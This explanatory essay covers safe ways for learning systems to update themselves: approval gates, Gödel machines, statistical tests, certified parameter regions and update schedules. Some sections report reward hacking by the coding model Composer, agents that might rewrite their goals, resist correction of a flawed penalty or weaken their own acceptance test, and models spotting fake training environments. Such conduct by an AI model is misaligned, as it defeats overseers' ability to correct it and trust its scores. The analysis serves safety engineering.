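In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adapted during flight. The pilot could switch off the experimental system and return to the conventional controls. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a jam in part of the tail. According to NASA's flight-test report, adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll. Engineers had to examine pitch and roll separately because an improvement in one did not guarantee safety in the other.

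### The US Navy's framework for continual learning

An image classifier has no safe action, such as braking, to fall back on. Goodman and colleagues designed their 2023 framework for software that would track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. The framework controls which learned parameters come into use, whereas Simplex controls individual actions.

Several classifiers work together, each with two sets of parameters. The active set keeps learning, while the reserved set changes only when the active set replaces it. This requires three conditions:

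1. A human supervisor approves, or someone has switched off the requirement for approval.
2. The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current parameters fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and someone has set the system to maximise performance.

Other components check for problems during operation. One measures how much the incoming images differ from the training data. Another checks the classifiers against the requirements and tests them on stored examples to detect forgetting. This second component can warn the users, start retraining or shut the system down. It can't measure accuracy on live images because they are unlabelled, so it uses confidence scores instead.

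In the tests with rotated digits, confidence correlated with accuracy, and the monitor raised an alarm when low confidence indicated that two of the three setups no longer met the requirements. This evidence is useful but limited because the researchers ran each set of trials only three times and a classifier can be confidently wrong. The framework also includes a component to predict future conditions and another to certify that the system will keep meeting its requirements, but Goodman and colleagues left testing both for later work.

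## Letting a system approve its own updates

The Navy's framework has a setting that removes the human supervisor and lets software alone decide when to switch to new parameters. Each change then needs a justification that doesn't rely on a person's judgement, and the strongest would be a mathematical proof.

### Requiring a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that works through possible proofs. The searcher looks for a proof that

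u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching),

where u is the expected utility, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because a machine that keeps searching could still find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting for any such rewrite.

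A system could easily prove that some changes are useful. Schmidhuber's example is a subroutine that could be made to run twice as fast, which is worth the moment it takes to install the new version. A delivery robot might prove that faster route-finding code is useful if the code returns the same routes. The robot could hardly prove that a retrained braking policy will cause fewer collisions, because that depends on what pedestrians do.

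The proof also relies on the axioms the machine starts with, which describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and the ways its surroundings may respond. These axioms can express uncertainty, for example as a set of possible probability distributions. But if the axioms set the friction coefficient at 0.3 or more, a robot could prove that braking late is safe and then slide into someone on ice. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful, including a harmful one.

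Even with true and consistent axioms, the machine will miss some good rewrites. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real computer also has limited time to search. People routinely accept engineering changes on evidence without proof, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that people can't do much either if no proof exists.

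### Replacing the proof with a test

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own code, using empirical evaluation to guide its search and requiring no proof. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) warn that such systems choose changes to themselves on limited evidence, so some of those changes may look good only by luck.

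Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep the requirement to justify every change but accept a statistical test instead of a proof. The procedure has five steps:

1. Propose changes and screen them on development data.
2. Freeze one candidate, the incumbent, the score and the rule for sampling test data.
3. Reserve a share of the error budget before seeing any of the new results.
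4. Compare the two models on fresh data, and adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Record the share as spent, even if the test failed or crashed, and continue from whichever model is now in use.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the test needs only the cases that exactly one model gets right. A candidate no better than the incumbent should get at most about half of these right, like heads in fair coin tosses. In the earlier example, with 300 repairs and 200 regressions, the chance of 300 or more heads in 500 fair tosses is less than 1 in 100,000, so the candidate would pass easily.

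Passing the test supports a narrower claim than Schmidhuber's proof. It shows that the candidate probably has a higher average score on a stated kind of data, but not how the change will affect later updates. The result also applies only to what the engineers tested, so evidence that one trained model is better doesn't show that the training recipe will produce a better model next time.

### How errors accumulate, and what a budget costs

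If each test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no improvement, the expected number of wrong acceptances in 100 tests is at most

0.05 + 0.05 + … + 0.05 = 100 × 0.05 = 5.

This holds whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent and none of the candidates is an improvement, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance can be as high as 99.4%. A company that updates its robots monthly takes more than eight years to reach its hundredth test, while software that tests a new candidate every hour takes just over four days.

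An error budget fixes the total instead. If the k-th test has an error rate of at most αₖ, the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, so the shares have to add up to no more than the budget δ. One choice is

αₖ = 6δ / (π²k²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests the system runs, so nobody has to decide the number in advance.

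Smaller shares require more data. For scores between 0 and 1, a sufficient number of test cases for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality is

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the candidate's true gain and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. The table takes δ = 0.05, a gain of one percentage point and β = 0.2. The last column uses the faster schedule from Liu and Xiong, who halve the share at every round.

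| Test | Share 6δ/(π²k²) | Scenes needed | Scenes needed if the share halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 197,000 | 203,000 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 339,000 | 391,000 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 467,000 | 1.9 million |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 589,000 | 15 million |

A single test at 5% would need 180,000 scenes. The hundredth test under the first schedule has a ten-thousandth of the first test's share but needs only 2.4 times the data, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/αₖ. Halving is reasonable for Liu and Xiong's procedure, which stops at the first round without a certified gain, but it would require a lot of data for a system meant to run for years. The coin-toss test needs much less data in either case. If the two models disagree on 5% of scenes, it needs roughly 3,000 scenes for a single test at 5% and roughly 14,000 for the hundredth test under the first schedule.

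### What the statistical version achieved

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a small numerical problem, in which a program chose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals. They ran 2,000 simulated histories of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the histories included a harmful change. With the full procedure, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. The full procedure needed about nine times as many evaluations.

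However, the error budget didn't cause that improvement. An ordinary test at 5% each time also made no errors, finished with a slightly higher success rate and used fewer evaluations. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the eight-task screen made no errors.

In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce wrong acceptances. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of histories contained one, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the repeated 5% test. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest possible gains were small, the budgeted system accepted 0.32 good updates per history, compared with 1.30 for the repeated test, and its final performance was about a quarter as high.

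The one trial with a real learning system was short. An image classifier went through two rounds of further training, with 25,000 fresh comparisons after each. In the first round, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the incumbent alone 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the system kept the incumbent. The trial shows that the procedure can run from end to end, but two rounds are too few to estimate how often it would err over hundreds. Wu and colleagues also no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the confidence bounds didn't support them.

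A system with a fixed budget may eventually stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, even over an endless series of tests. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the last update will be accepted. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon's 2021 study of approval rules for medical software with identifying the same decline in a system's power to approve good updates.

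A worse problem for the delivery fleet is that a test can make no errors and still accept a harmful series of updates. The summer updates gradually worsened braking on ice. If each one also slightly reduced average collisions, a test of average collisions would correctly pass them all, and none would count as a mistake against the error budget. A separate test for icy trips would need its own share of that budget.

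### Certifying a region of parameters

Testing each candidate is impractical for an online learner, which may change its parameters thousands of times a day. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify many possible models at once instead. Let θ be the current parameters, and let φ measure failure, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They look for a connected region T around θ such that

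average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ c for every θ′ in T,

where the average is over the inputs x and correct answers y that the model will meet, and c is the highest permitted failure rate. Any update that stays inside T then meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it. Even poisoned data can't push the failure rate on that task above c.

The region is usually a box, which sets a minimum and maximum value for each parameter. To check a box, software calculates the range of outputs that parameters inside it could produce for each test input. It then assumes the worst case, in which the right answer gets its lowest possible score and every wrong answer gets its highest. If enough answers are still right, the whole box passes. An optimiser enlarges the box while trying to keep this worst case within the limit, and a final check determines whether the enlarged box is valid.

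When training produces parameters outside the box, the software projects them to the nearest point inside by moving each out-of-range parameter to the nearest end of its range. If the model later learns a second task, engineers certify a box for that task too and allow only parameters that lie in both boxes.

The check uses a finite sample, so it needs a margin. With N independent test examples and a permitted error probability β, Hoeffding's inequality requires the worst-case failure rate in the sample to be at most

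c − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For N = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the worst model in the box must therefore score at least 91.2% by this calculation. The examples used for this check should not have been used to shape the box.

This way of checking also avoids the accumulation problem. The guarantee covers every model in the box simultaneously, so the company incurs the risk of error β only once, however many updates it makes within the box. It adds to this risk only when it certifies another box.

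### An example with two parameters

Imagine that a robot's braking depends on only two learned numbers, a and b. It starts to brake when an obstacle is closer than a + bv metres, where v is its speed. At its full speed of 2 metres per second on dry stone, it needs 0.69 metres to stop with the usual clearance and allowance for sensor error. The company also doesn't want it to brake for anything more than 1.1 metres away, because it would keep stopping on busy pavements. At full speed, the two requirements are

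0.69 ≤ a + 2b ≤ 1.1.

The current values are a = 0.4 and b = 0.25, so the robot starts to brake at 0.9 metres. Engineers propose a box with a between 0.3 and 0.5 and b between 0.2 and 0.3. They need to check only the lowest corner, which gives 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 metres, and the highest, which gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 metres. These results show that every point in the box meets both requirements.

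| Proposed a, b | Braking distance proposed | After projection | Braking distance after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.22 | 0.89 m | No change | 0.89 m |
| 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 m | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 m |
| 0.25, 0.28 | 0.81 m | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.86 m |

The projection corrects the dangerous second proposal. It also changes the third, which was already safe, because the box covers only part of the safe region. A larger box, or a permitted region of a different shape, could have allowed the third proposal.

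Next, the company wants the robot to stop safely on wet stone, where the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the robot needs 0.76 metres to stop. A second box, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.18 and 0.28, meets that requirement. The two boxes overlap where a is between 0.4 and 0.5 and b is between 0.2 and 0.28, and any values there are acceptable on both surfaces.

On packed snow, however, the robot would have to start braking about 1.7 metres away, and no point in the first box gives more than 1.1 metres. A system that could update itself only within that box could not learn to brake early enough on snow, which is what it would most need to learn in winter. The company would have to change a requirement or let the policy take the surface into account, and then certify a new region.

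### How well the regions work in practice

The same conflict appeared in experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. In one, a small network learned to recognise two digits and then two more while its parameters stayed in a region certified for the first pair. With an ordinary region, its accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. When the researchers used a little data from the second task in advance to decide which parameters needed room to move, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely from run to run. A company that can guess what its robots will have to learn next could therefore certify a much more useful region.

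Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to find the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and an earlier method that also gives guarantees took 70.

For larger models, the researchers updated only the last part of the network. For image recognition, they trained the final part of a standard network and kept the rest fixed. For hate-speech detection, they trained a single layer on top of the outputs of large language models. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data, sometimes with a small loss on the new data. The calculated output ranges become looser as networks get deeper, and the early layers may end up with almost no freedom to change. For the camera model of a delivery robot, certified updates look realistic for the last layer but not for the whole model, at least with boxes.

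### What the certificate omits

The certificate covers only the requirements someone wrote down. If engineers certify a region for detecting pedestrians, an update within that region could still make the model worse at detecting bollards. In a robot that takes spoken instructions, such an update could make the robot more likely to obey an instruction to cut across tram tracks.

The requirement is also usually an average, so it can hide regressions in critical scenes. Engineers can reduce this risk by certifying a separate region for those scenes and allowing only updates that fall within both regions, but this further limits how much the model can learn.

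Finally, the guarantee applies only to inputs like those in the certification data, so a region certified on summer images provides no assurance about performance in snow. The company would still need monitors for distribution shift and an independent fallback controller.

### Agents that could change their own goals

So far, the goal and the acceptance test have stayed fixed while the model changed. An agent that can alter its own software might change them too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would have a reason to do so. In its model, each action can also select the utility function or policy that the agent will use next. Whether the agent has a reason to change them depends on how it evaluates the future.

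Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for each punctual delivery and 0 for each late one, is punctual 90% of the time, and discounts each successive delivery by a further factor of 0.99. The expected value of carrying on is 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. The agent could instead replace its utility function with one that is always 1, but it would then have no reason to deliver anything.

| Kind of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the change | Result |
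|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 90 | 100 | It changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 90 | 90 | It is indifferent and may change by accident |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 90 | 0 | It keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal in every situation. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, the earlier result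 shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas theirs rules out harmful modifications under all optimal policies.

The worry therefore doesn't arise for an agent that predicts the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current goal, or for ordinary learning within fixed rules, which Everitt and colleagues don't count as self-modification. For example, a robot that adjusts its braking after a skid is still following the same learning procedure.

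However, their proof requires the agent to know which actions would modify it and what the consequences would be, and to start with an optimal policy. No trained system is known to meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its reward signal, which it could do without changing its utility function.

A stable goal can be a problem because it preserves any flaws in its first version. Suppose the company discovers that the robot's penalty for collisions is too low and tries to raise it. The correction would make things worse by the robot's current goal, so a realistic agent would have a reason to resist it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such an agent might also switch off its own exploration or stop learning what people value.

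### Agents that could change the acceptance test

Wang, Dorchen and Jin study a different risk, which they call the utility-learning tension. A change may improve an agent's measured performance while making it unable to learn reliably from its data. In their example, a learner uses a polynomial to separate two classes of points on a line, and can raise the degree whenever doing so improves its measured utility. A polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labelling of 100 different points, even a random one, so a perfect score on those points would be no evidence that the learner had found a real pattern.

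They measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. They prove, as their main theorem, that the agent can still learn reliably, whatever the source of its data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of all the models that its own changes could ever lead to. Without that limit, the agent loses the general guarantee, though a larger model isn't necessarily worse, because modern networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts.

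The proposed safeguard, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

and the new model belongs to a family that engineers fixed in advance, with a limited VC dimension. Here ε is the largest likely error in either measurement, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Because ε covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the same validation data for every change, much as a certified box covers every model inside it. There is again a limit on the number of updates. If the error starts at 10%, the best model in the family has an error of 5%, and τ is half a percentage point, the agent can make at most 10 changes.

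Wang and colleagues report theorems but no experiments, and they state that the guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gate. An agent that gains from accepted changes may have an incentive to do so. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too, and they don't claim to solve this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to human feedback and other safety measures, which stop working if an agent's changes to itself make it unresponsive to correction.

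The Gödel machine avoids the regress in theory, because it may replace its own proof searcher only after proving under the existing rules that the replacement is worthwhile, taking into account its effect on all later rewrites. A statistical test provides no equivalent guarantee. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the allowed error has been used behind a boundary that no candidate can alter, and they require a separate justification for changing any of them.

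For the delivery fleet, ordinary engineering can provide such a boundary. The learner can run on the robots with permission to write only the braking parameters, while the acceptance test runs on a separate computer that the learner can't write to. Restarting the software must not reset the error budget. A person should approve any change to the test, even if nobody reviews the individual updates.

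## Choosing between batch and online learning, and how often to update

A model may cause slightly more harm each day as it ages, and each update may introduce a new fault. The best update interval depends on how fast the harm from ageing grows and how much risk each update adds.

### A cost model for the interval

Suppose the extra harm from an outdated model starts at zero after each update and grows by k per day. If the company updates every h days, this harm averages kh/2 per day. Let c be the expected harm from one update, mostly from faults that the tests miss. Spread over the interval, it adds c/h per day, so the daily cost is

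C(h) = kh/2 + c/h.

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where the slope, k/2 − c/h², is zero, which gives

h = √(2c/k).

With k = 1 and c = 50, the company should update every 10 days, at a cost of 10 per day. If c falls to 2, it should update every 2 days, at a cost of 2 per day.

The delivery company can measure harm in minor collisions. In the earlier January example, releasing a candidate carried an expected harm of about 2 collisions. If the fleet's daily collisions rise by 0.01 for each day since the last update, the best interval between updates is 20 days. In a changeable autumn the rise might be four times as fast, which would halve the interval to 10 days.

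Rough estimates of k and c are good enough for this purpose. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more, and being that far off takes a fourfold error in k or c. Serious injuries are much harder to include in c because they are so rare.

### Why skipping the review can backfire

In the model, frequent updates are attractive only if c stays small. Suppose c is 2 with careful review and 50 without it. If a company drops the review so that it can update every day, its daily total is 0.5 + 50 = 50.5. Even at the best interval for unreviewed updates, 10 days, the daily total is 10, compared with 2 at the best interval for reviewed updates.

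The world keeps changing while people review a candidate model. If review takes d days, every model is already d days old when it enters service, which adds kd to the daily loss whatever the update interval. With k = 1, the daily loss is d + 2 with review and 10 without it, so review is worthwhile if it takes less than 8 days. In general, review must take less time than the difference between the best update intervals without and with review, which are 10 and 2 days here. If staff can review only one candidate at a time, they can't update every 2 days when each review takes longer than that, so review must take less than about six and a half days to be worthwhile.

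### Timetables and alarms

Because models don't always decline steadily, Wan, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Enough to Decide*, count change instead of days. They study small devices that download models from a server. Their method adds up the differences between successive server models, and the device downloads the latest one when the total passes a threshold Γ. Over H rounds, with total change W and a cost of c per download, the combined cost is below

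HΓ + cW/Γ.

This bound is lowest at Γ = √(cW/H), another square-root rule. In simulations, one version of the method cut the combined cost by 6.15% compared with a simpler rule. But Wan and colleagues assume that the server's latest model is close to the best possible, so their method determines when an update is worth downloading but doesn't check that it is safe.

Sometimes the best number of updates is zero. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, proved that over T periods the cheapest schedule includes at most

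T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period, and L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. Over 12 months with α = 1, a difference of 1 percentage point allows at most two retrainings. If the difference is half a point, the bound is negative, and the company should leave the model alone.

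A company could also retrain only when an alarm signals that errors have risen. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this with retraining on a fixed timetable in 3,933 runs, with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. For models that stayed locked between retrainings, the timetable did better after both sudden and gradual changes. On artificial data with a sudden change, accuracy afterwards was 70.3% with the timetable, 61.8% with an alarm based on the error rate, and 61.4% with an alarm based on a statistical test of whether the errors had changed.

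Random noise often triggered all of the error-rate alarm's allowed retrainings before the real change came. The statistical test rarely reacted to gradual change. Alarms did slightly better when conditions alternated between two states, as the seasons do, but the advantage could have been due to chance. Scheduled updates can also be missed if retraining takes too long. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but training and deploying the model took 520, so the system skipped every second update.

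### Planning updates under a safety budget

In the cost model, c is the same for every update. In practice, a candidate trained on slightly more data than the incumbent may be better or worse by chance, while one trained on much more data is more likely to be better. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, use this difference to plan a series of updates before anyone has trained the candidates. They call an update unsafe if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces. Their method looks for the schedule with the highest expected value, subject to keeping the expected number of unsafe updates within a budget ε.

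Suppose a company trains one candidate a month for four months, and each is on average one point better than the last. The first enters service immediately. The chance that a newer candidate is worse than the model in service is 31% if it is one month newer, 24% if two months newer and 19% if three.

| Months with an update | Average gain over never updating | Expected unsafe updates |
|---|---|---|
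| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1.50 | 0.93 |

With a budget of 0.25, the company should update once, in month 3.

Listing every schedule is impractical for longer plans, since 60 candidates allow about 576 quadrillion of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore represent the problem as a graph, with one point for each candidate and one for the end of the plan. A line from candidate i to candidate j means keeping i in service until j is ready and then switching. The line has a reward R, which is i's expected value multiplied by its share of the total time, and a risk S, which is the probability that j is worse than i. A schedule is a path from the first candidate to the end. Its expected number of unsafe updates is the sum of S along the path, even if the failures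 are related, because expected values always add.

The best path comes from dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. For each point j and each amount of budget b, the program stores the highest reward of any path that reaches j within that budget:

F(j, b) = max over earlier i of [F(i, b − S) + R].

It works forward from the first candidate, then traces the best path back from the end. To estimate R and S, engineers run the same training procedure on many past data sequences and count how often a later candidate was worse than an earlier one.

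### How waiting reduces the risk

Suppose the candidates' value rises by μ per period on average, with random variation σ. Over h periods, the average gain is μh, but the standard deviation grows only to σ√h. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that an update is unsafe is

Φ(−μ√h/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When μ/σ = 0.5, waiting 4 periods gives Φ(−1), or 16%, and waiting 16 gives Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The next table applies this to a plan of 48 periods.

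| Periods between updates | Chance that an update is unsafe | Updates | Expected unsafe updates | Average age of the policy in service, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 47 | 14.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16% | 11 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 5 | 0.33 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 2.3% | 2 | 0.05 | 7.5 |

The risk falls to about 0.23% after 32 periods and 0.023% after 49, so each further tenfold reduction takes only another 16 or 17 periods. Noise has a larger effect on the wait. If μ/σ were only 0.25, reaching 2.3% would take 64 periods instead of 16. It is therefore best to update often while learning is fast and steady, and to wait longer when progress is slow or erratic.

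Zhou and colleagues tested their method at three noise levels, using 400 simulated learning histories of 60 candidates each at every level. At the lowest noise level and a budget of 0.01 unsafe updates, their schedule captured 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for the best evenly spaced schedule. Their method did at least as well as every alternative at every budget, largely because the alternatives were all schedules that the program could have chosen and the comparison used the same estimates that the program had optimised.

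They also used records from the International Stroke Trial, in which doctors randomly assigned patients to receive aspirin or not. The researchers resampled the records to create 500 learning histories, each with 46 candidate rules for deciding which patients should get aspirin. Updating at every opportunity would have produced about 22.5 unsafe updates out of 45, no better than chance. Of the schedules the method found that included any update, even the most cautious had 0.43 expected unsafe updates. On these data, a company with a strict limit on unsafe updates should have kept its first policy. The researchers chose and scored the schedules on the same held-out patients, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

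Several of the method's assumptions would fail for the delivery fleet. The method assumes that the choice of which policy to deploy doesn't affect the data for later candidates, but a policy that avoids a ramp stops collecting data about it. It also assumes a stable population, so that the only loss from waiting is the missed improvement. When snow falls, the deployed policy also gets worse, so a long wait causes a greater loss than the plan allows for. Finally, the method assumes that later candidates are better on average, which was not true of Li and colleagues' driving planners.

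The safety budget counts harmful updates but doesn't account for how much harm each one does, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. An update that adds one minor collision a year uses as much of the budget as one that doubles serious injuries. The schedule can also exceed the budget if the estimated probabilities are wrong. An extension of the method replaces these estimates with upper confidence bounds, but its proof requires many independent past histories, and a company with one fleet has only one. The schedule could still help the delivery company decide when to prepare candidates, as long as each one must also pass the acceptance test.

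### A new model every five hours

The coding model Composer gets updates far more often than any of these plans would suggest for a robot. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on the reactions of its users:

1. Collect billions of tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
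3. Adjust all the model's parameters.
4. Run a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
5. Release the new version if the results are good.

One reason for the five-hour cycle is that the training method works best on data from the version it is training. Data from earlier versions would make training harder and increase the chance of optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps.

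In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many versions failed the pre-release tests. That number would help to show how much those tests catch.

Composer's engineers describe two ways in which the model learned to exploit its reward. Composer uses tools, for example to read a file, and the training data originally left out any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward came from its edits and code it didn't write couldn't count against it.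 When monitoring showed that the rate of editing had begun to fall steeply, the engineers changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use increases the risk of such exploits, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and object, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". Simulated training does have this weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and try tricks to get a better reward. Cursor also reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, found unexpected exploits in artificial training tasks.

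The argument works only if users dislike the fault. Users' approval probably helped to strengthen the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, so more feedback of the same kind would have made the problem worse. Users may also approve of code that runs well but has a security hole they haven't noticed. The company therefore needs measurements other than users' reactions, such as the editing rate, which revealed that Composer was asking too many questions.

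Five hours of feedback from the delivery fleet would cover about 2,100 trips and an average of 0.4 minor collisions, which is far too little data to tell a good braking policy from a bad one. Bad braking can also cause injuries, which cannot be undone the way a programmer can delete a bad edit.

Some recommendation systems update at even shorter intervals. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that delaying updates by more than five minutes can measurably reduce how much people use a service. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model to the computers that serve users takes over 26 minutes, so Yu, Chen and colleagues train small corrections on those computers instead. In the cost model's terms, k is very large and the harm from one poor recommendation is small. Neither number would reflect slow effects,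 such as a gradual change in what people want to watch.

### The dispute over online learning

Read and Žliobaitė argue that pure online learning, in which the model changes after every example, is seldom necessary. Their first reason is that the correct answers rarely arrive in time. A pedestrian detector, for example, doesn't receive the correct answer after each image. The main exception is forecasting, where the correct answer becomes available once the forecast period has passed, without anyone having to label it.

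Their second reason is that each new example of a problem matters less than the one before, so the thousandth can wait for the next batch. They also know of no online method that is more accurate than all the alternatives, and they warn that such methods may be dangerous in safety-critical uses, where someone could interfere with the data. When conditions change abruptly, they would rather the system raise a warning than try to adapt.

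They accept that online learning may help when a system starts with no data or when conditions change so fast that old data soon become useless. They also consider it well suited to reinforcement learning and bandit problems, where the system sees the result of each action. Some of an autonomous robot's tasks are of this kind, so their argument for batch learning applies more strongly to the robot's perception model than to its policy.

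Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) defend the opposite view in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They argue that most real environments are too complex for any finite period of training to cover. The environment also changes after deployment, partly because of the system's own actions, and people's goals for the system may change too. If the system still receives a reward that measures its performance, they see little justification for ignoring it. They accept a fixed policy when further learning cannot improve it, as with a program that plays checkers perfectly.

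Their examples are commercial. Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions after such training, and users accepted them 28% more often. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft tested it extensively before full release, and it brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. These results are good evidence that continued learning can improve a commercial product, but a poor match between driver and passenger wastes only a few minutes. Both companies also get a clear reward signal many times a second, whereas a robot company hears about a serious injury a few times a year.

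Dasari's experiments give some support to online learning as well. On artificial data, a model that updated after every example reached 77% accuracy after the change, whether or not it was also retrained in batches. A locked model reached 66% with the best retraining timetable. On records of network attacks, the figures were 96% and 84%, but on loan defaults they were nearly the same, at 71.5% and 70.4%. However, the online learner received each correct answer immediately, while a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. Dasari also tested only a simple linear model and measured accuracy, not harm.

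The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues count Tab as a success for learning that never stops, although it learns through a series of released versions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes continual learning for robots as a loop of finding gaps, collecting data, updating offline, validating the result and then deploying it under controls. A robot can therefore keep learning for its whole life through batch updates, and the open question is when it also has to learn between them.

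### Changes within one mission

Online learning is most clearly needed when conditions change during a single mission. For example, a drone that picks up a heavy parcel has to fly differently within seconds. It also gets the correct answers to learn from almost immediately, because it can predict its own motion and then measure it. This is the forecasting case that Read and Žliobaitė accept.

In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), an extra load raised a real drone's mass by 35%. The drone returned to its intended height of 1 metre within about 7 seconds by changing 100 numbers, about 1% of the size of its network. Without adaptation, it stayed too low. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) tested walking robots that had trained beforehand and then learned from each new experience as it came. When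 the robot, its surroundings or its goal changed, this learning raised the success rate by up to 90% over the original policy.

A system can often adapt without changing its parameters. Engineers can train a policy under many conditions and add a second network that recognises the current condition from the system's recent movement. In *MAVEN* (2026), a single policy of this kind flew a drone round the same course three times, and the researchers changed the drone's mass between flights. The policy also coped with a loss of thrust.

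*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared recognizing a known condition with relearning it. When the wind changed to a direction the model had already learned, the drone recovered in about 1 second with its parameters fixed. The method from *Learning on the Fly* (2025), which fits a new correction to each change, took about 5 seconds. Recognition also lets engineers test the locked policy in every known wind before release.

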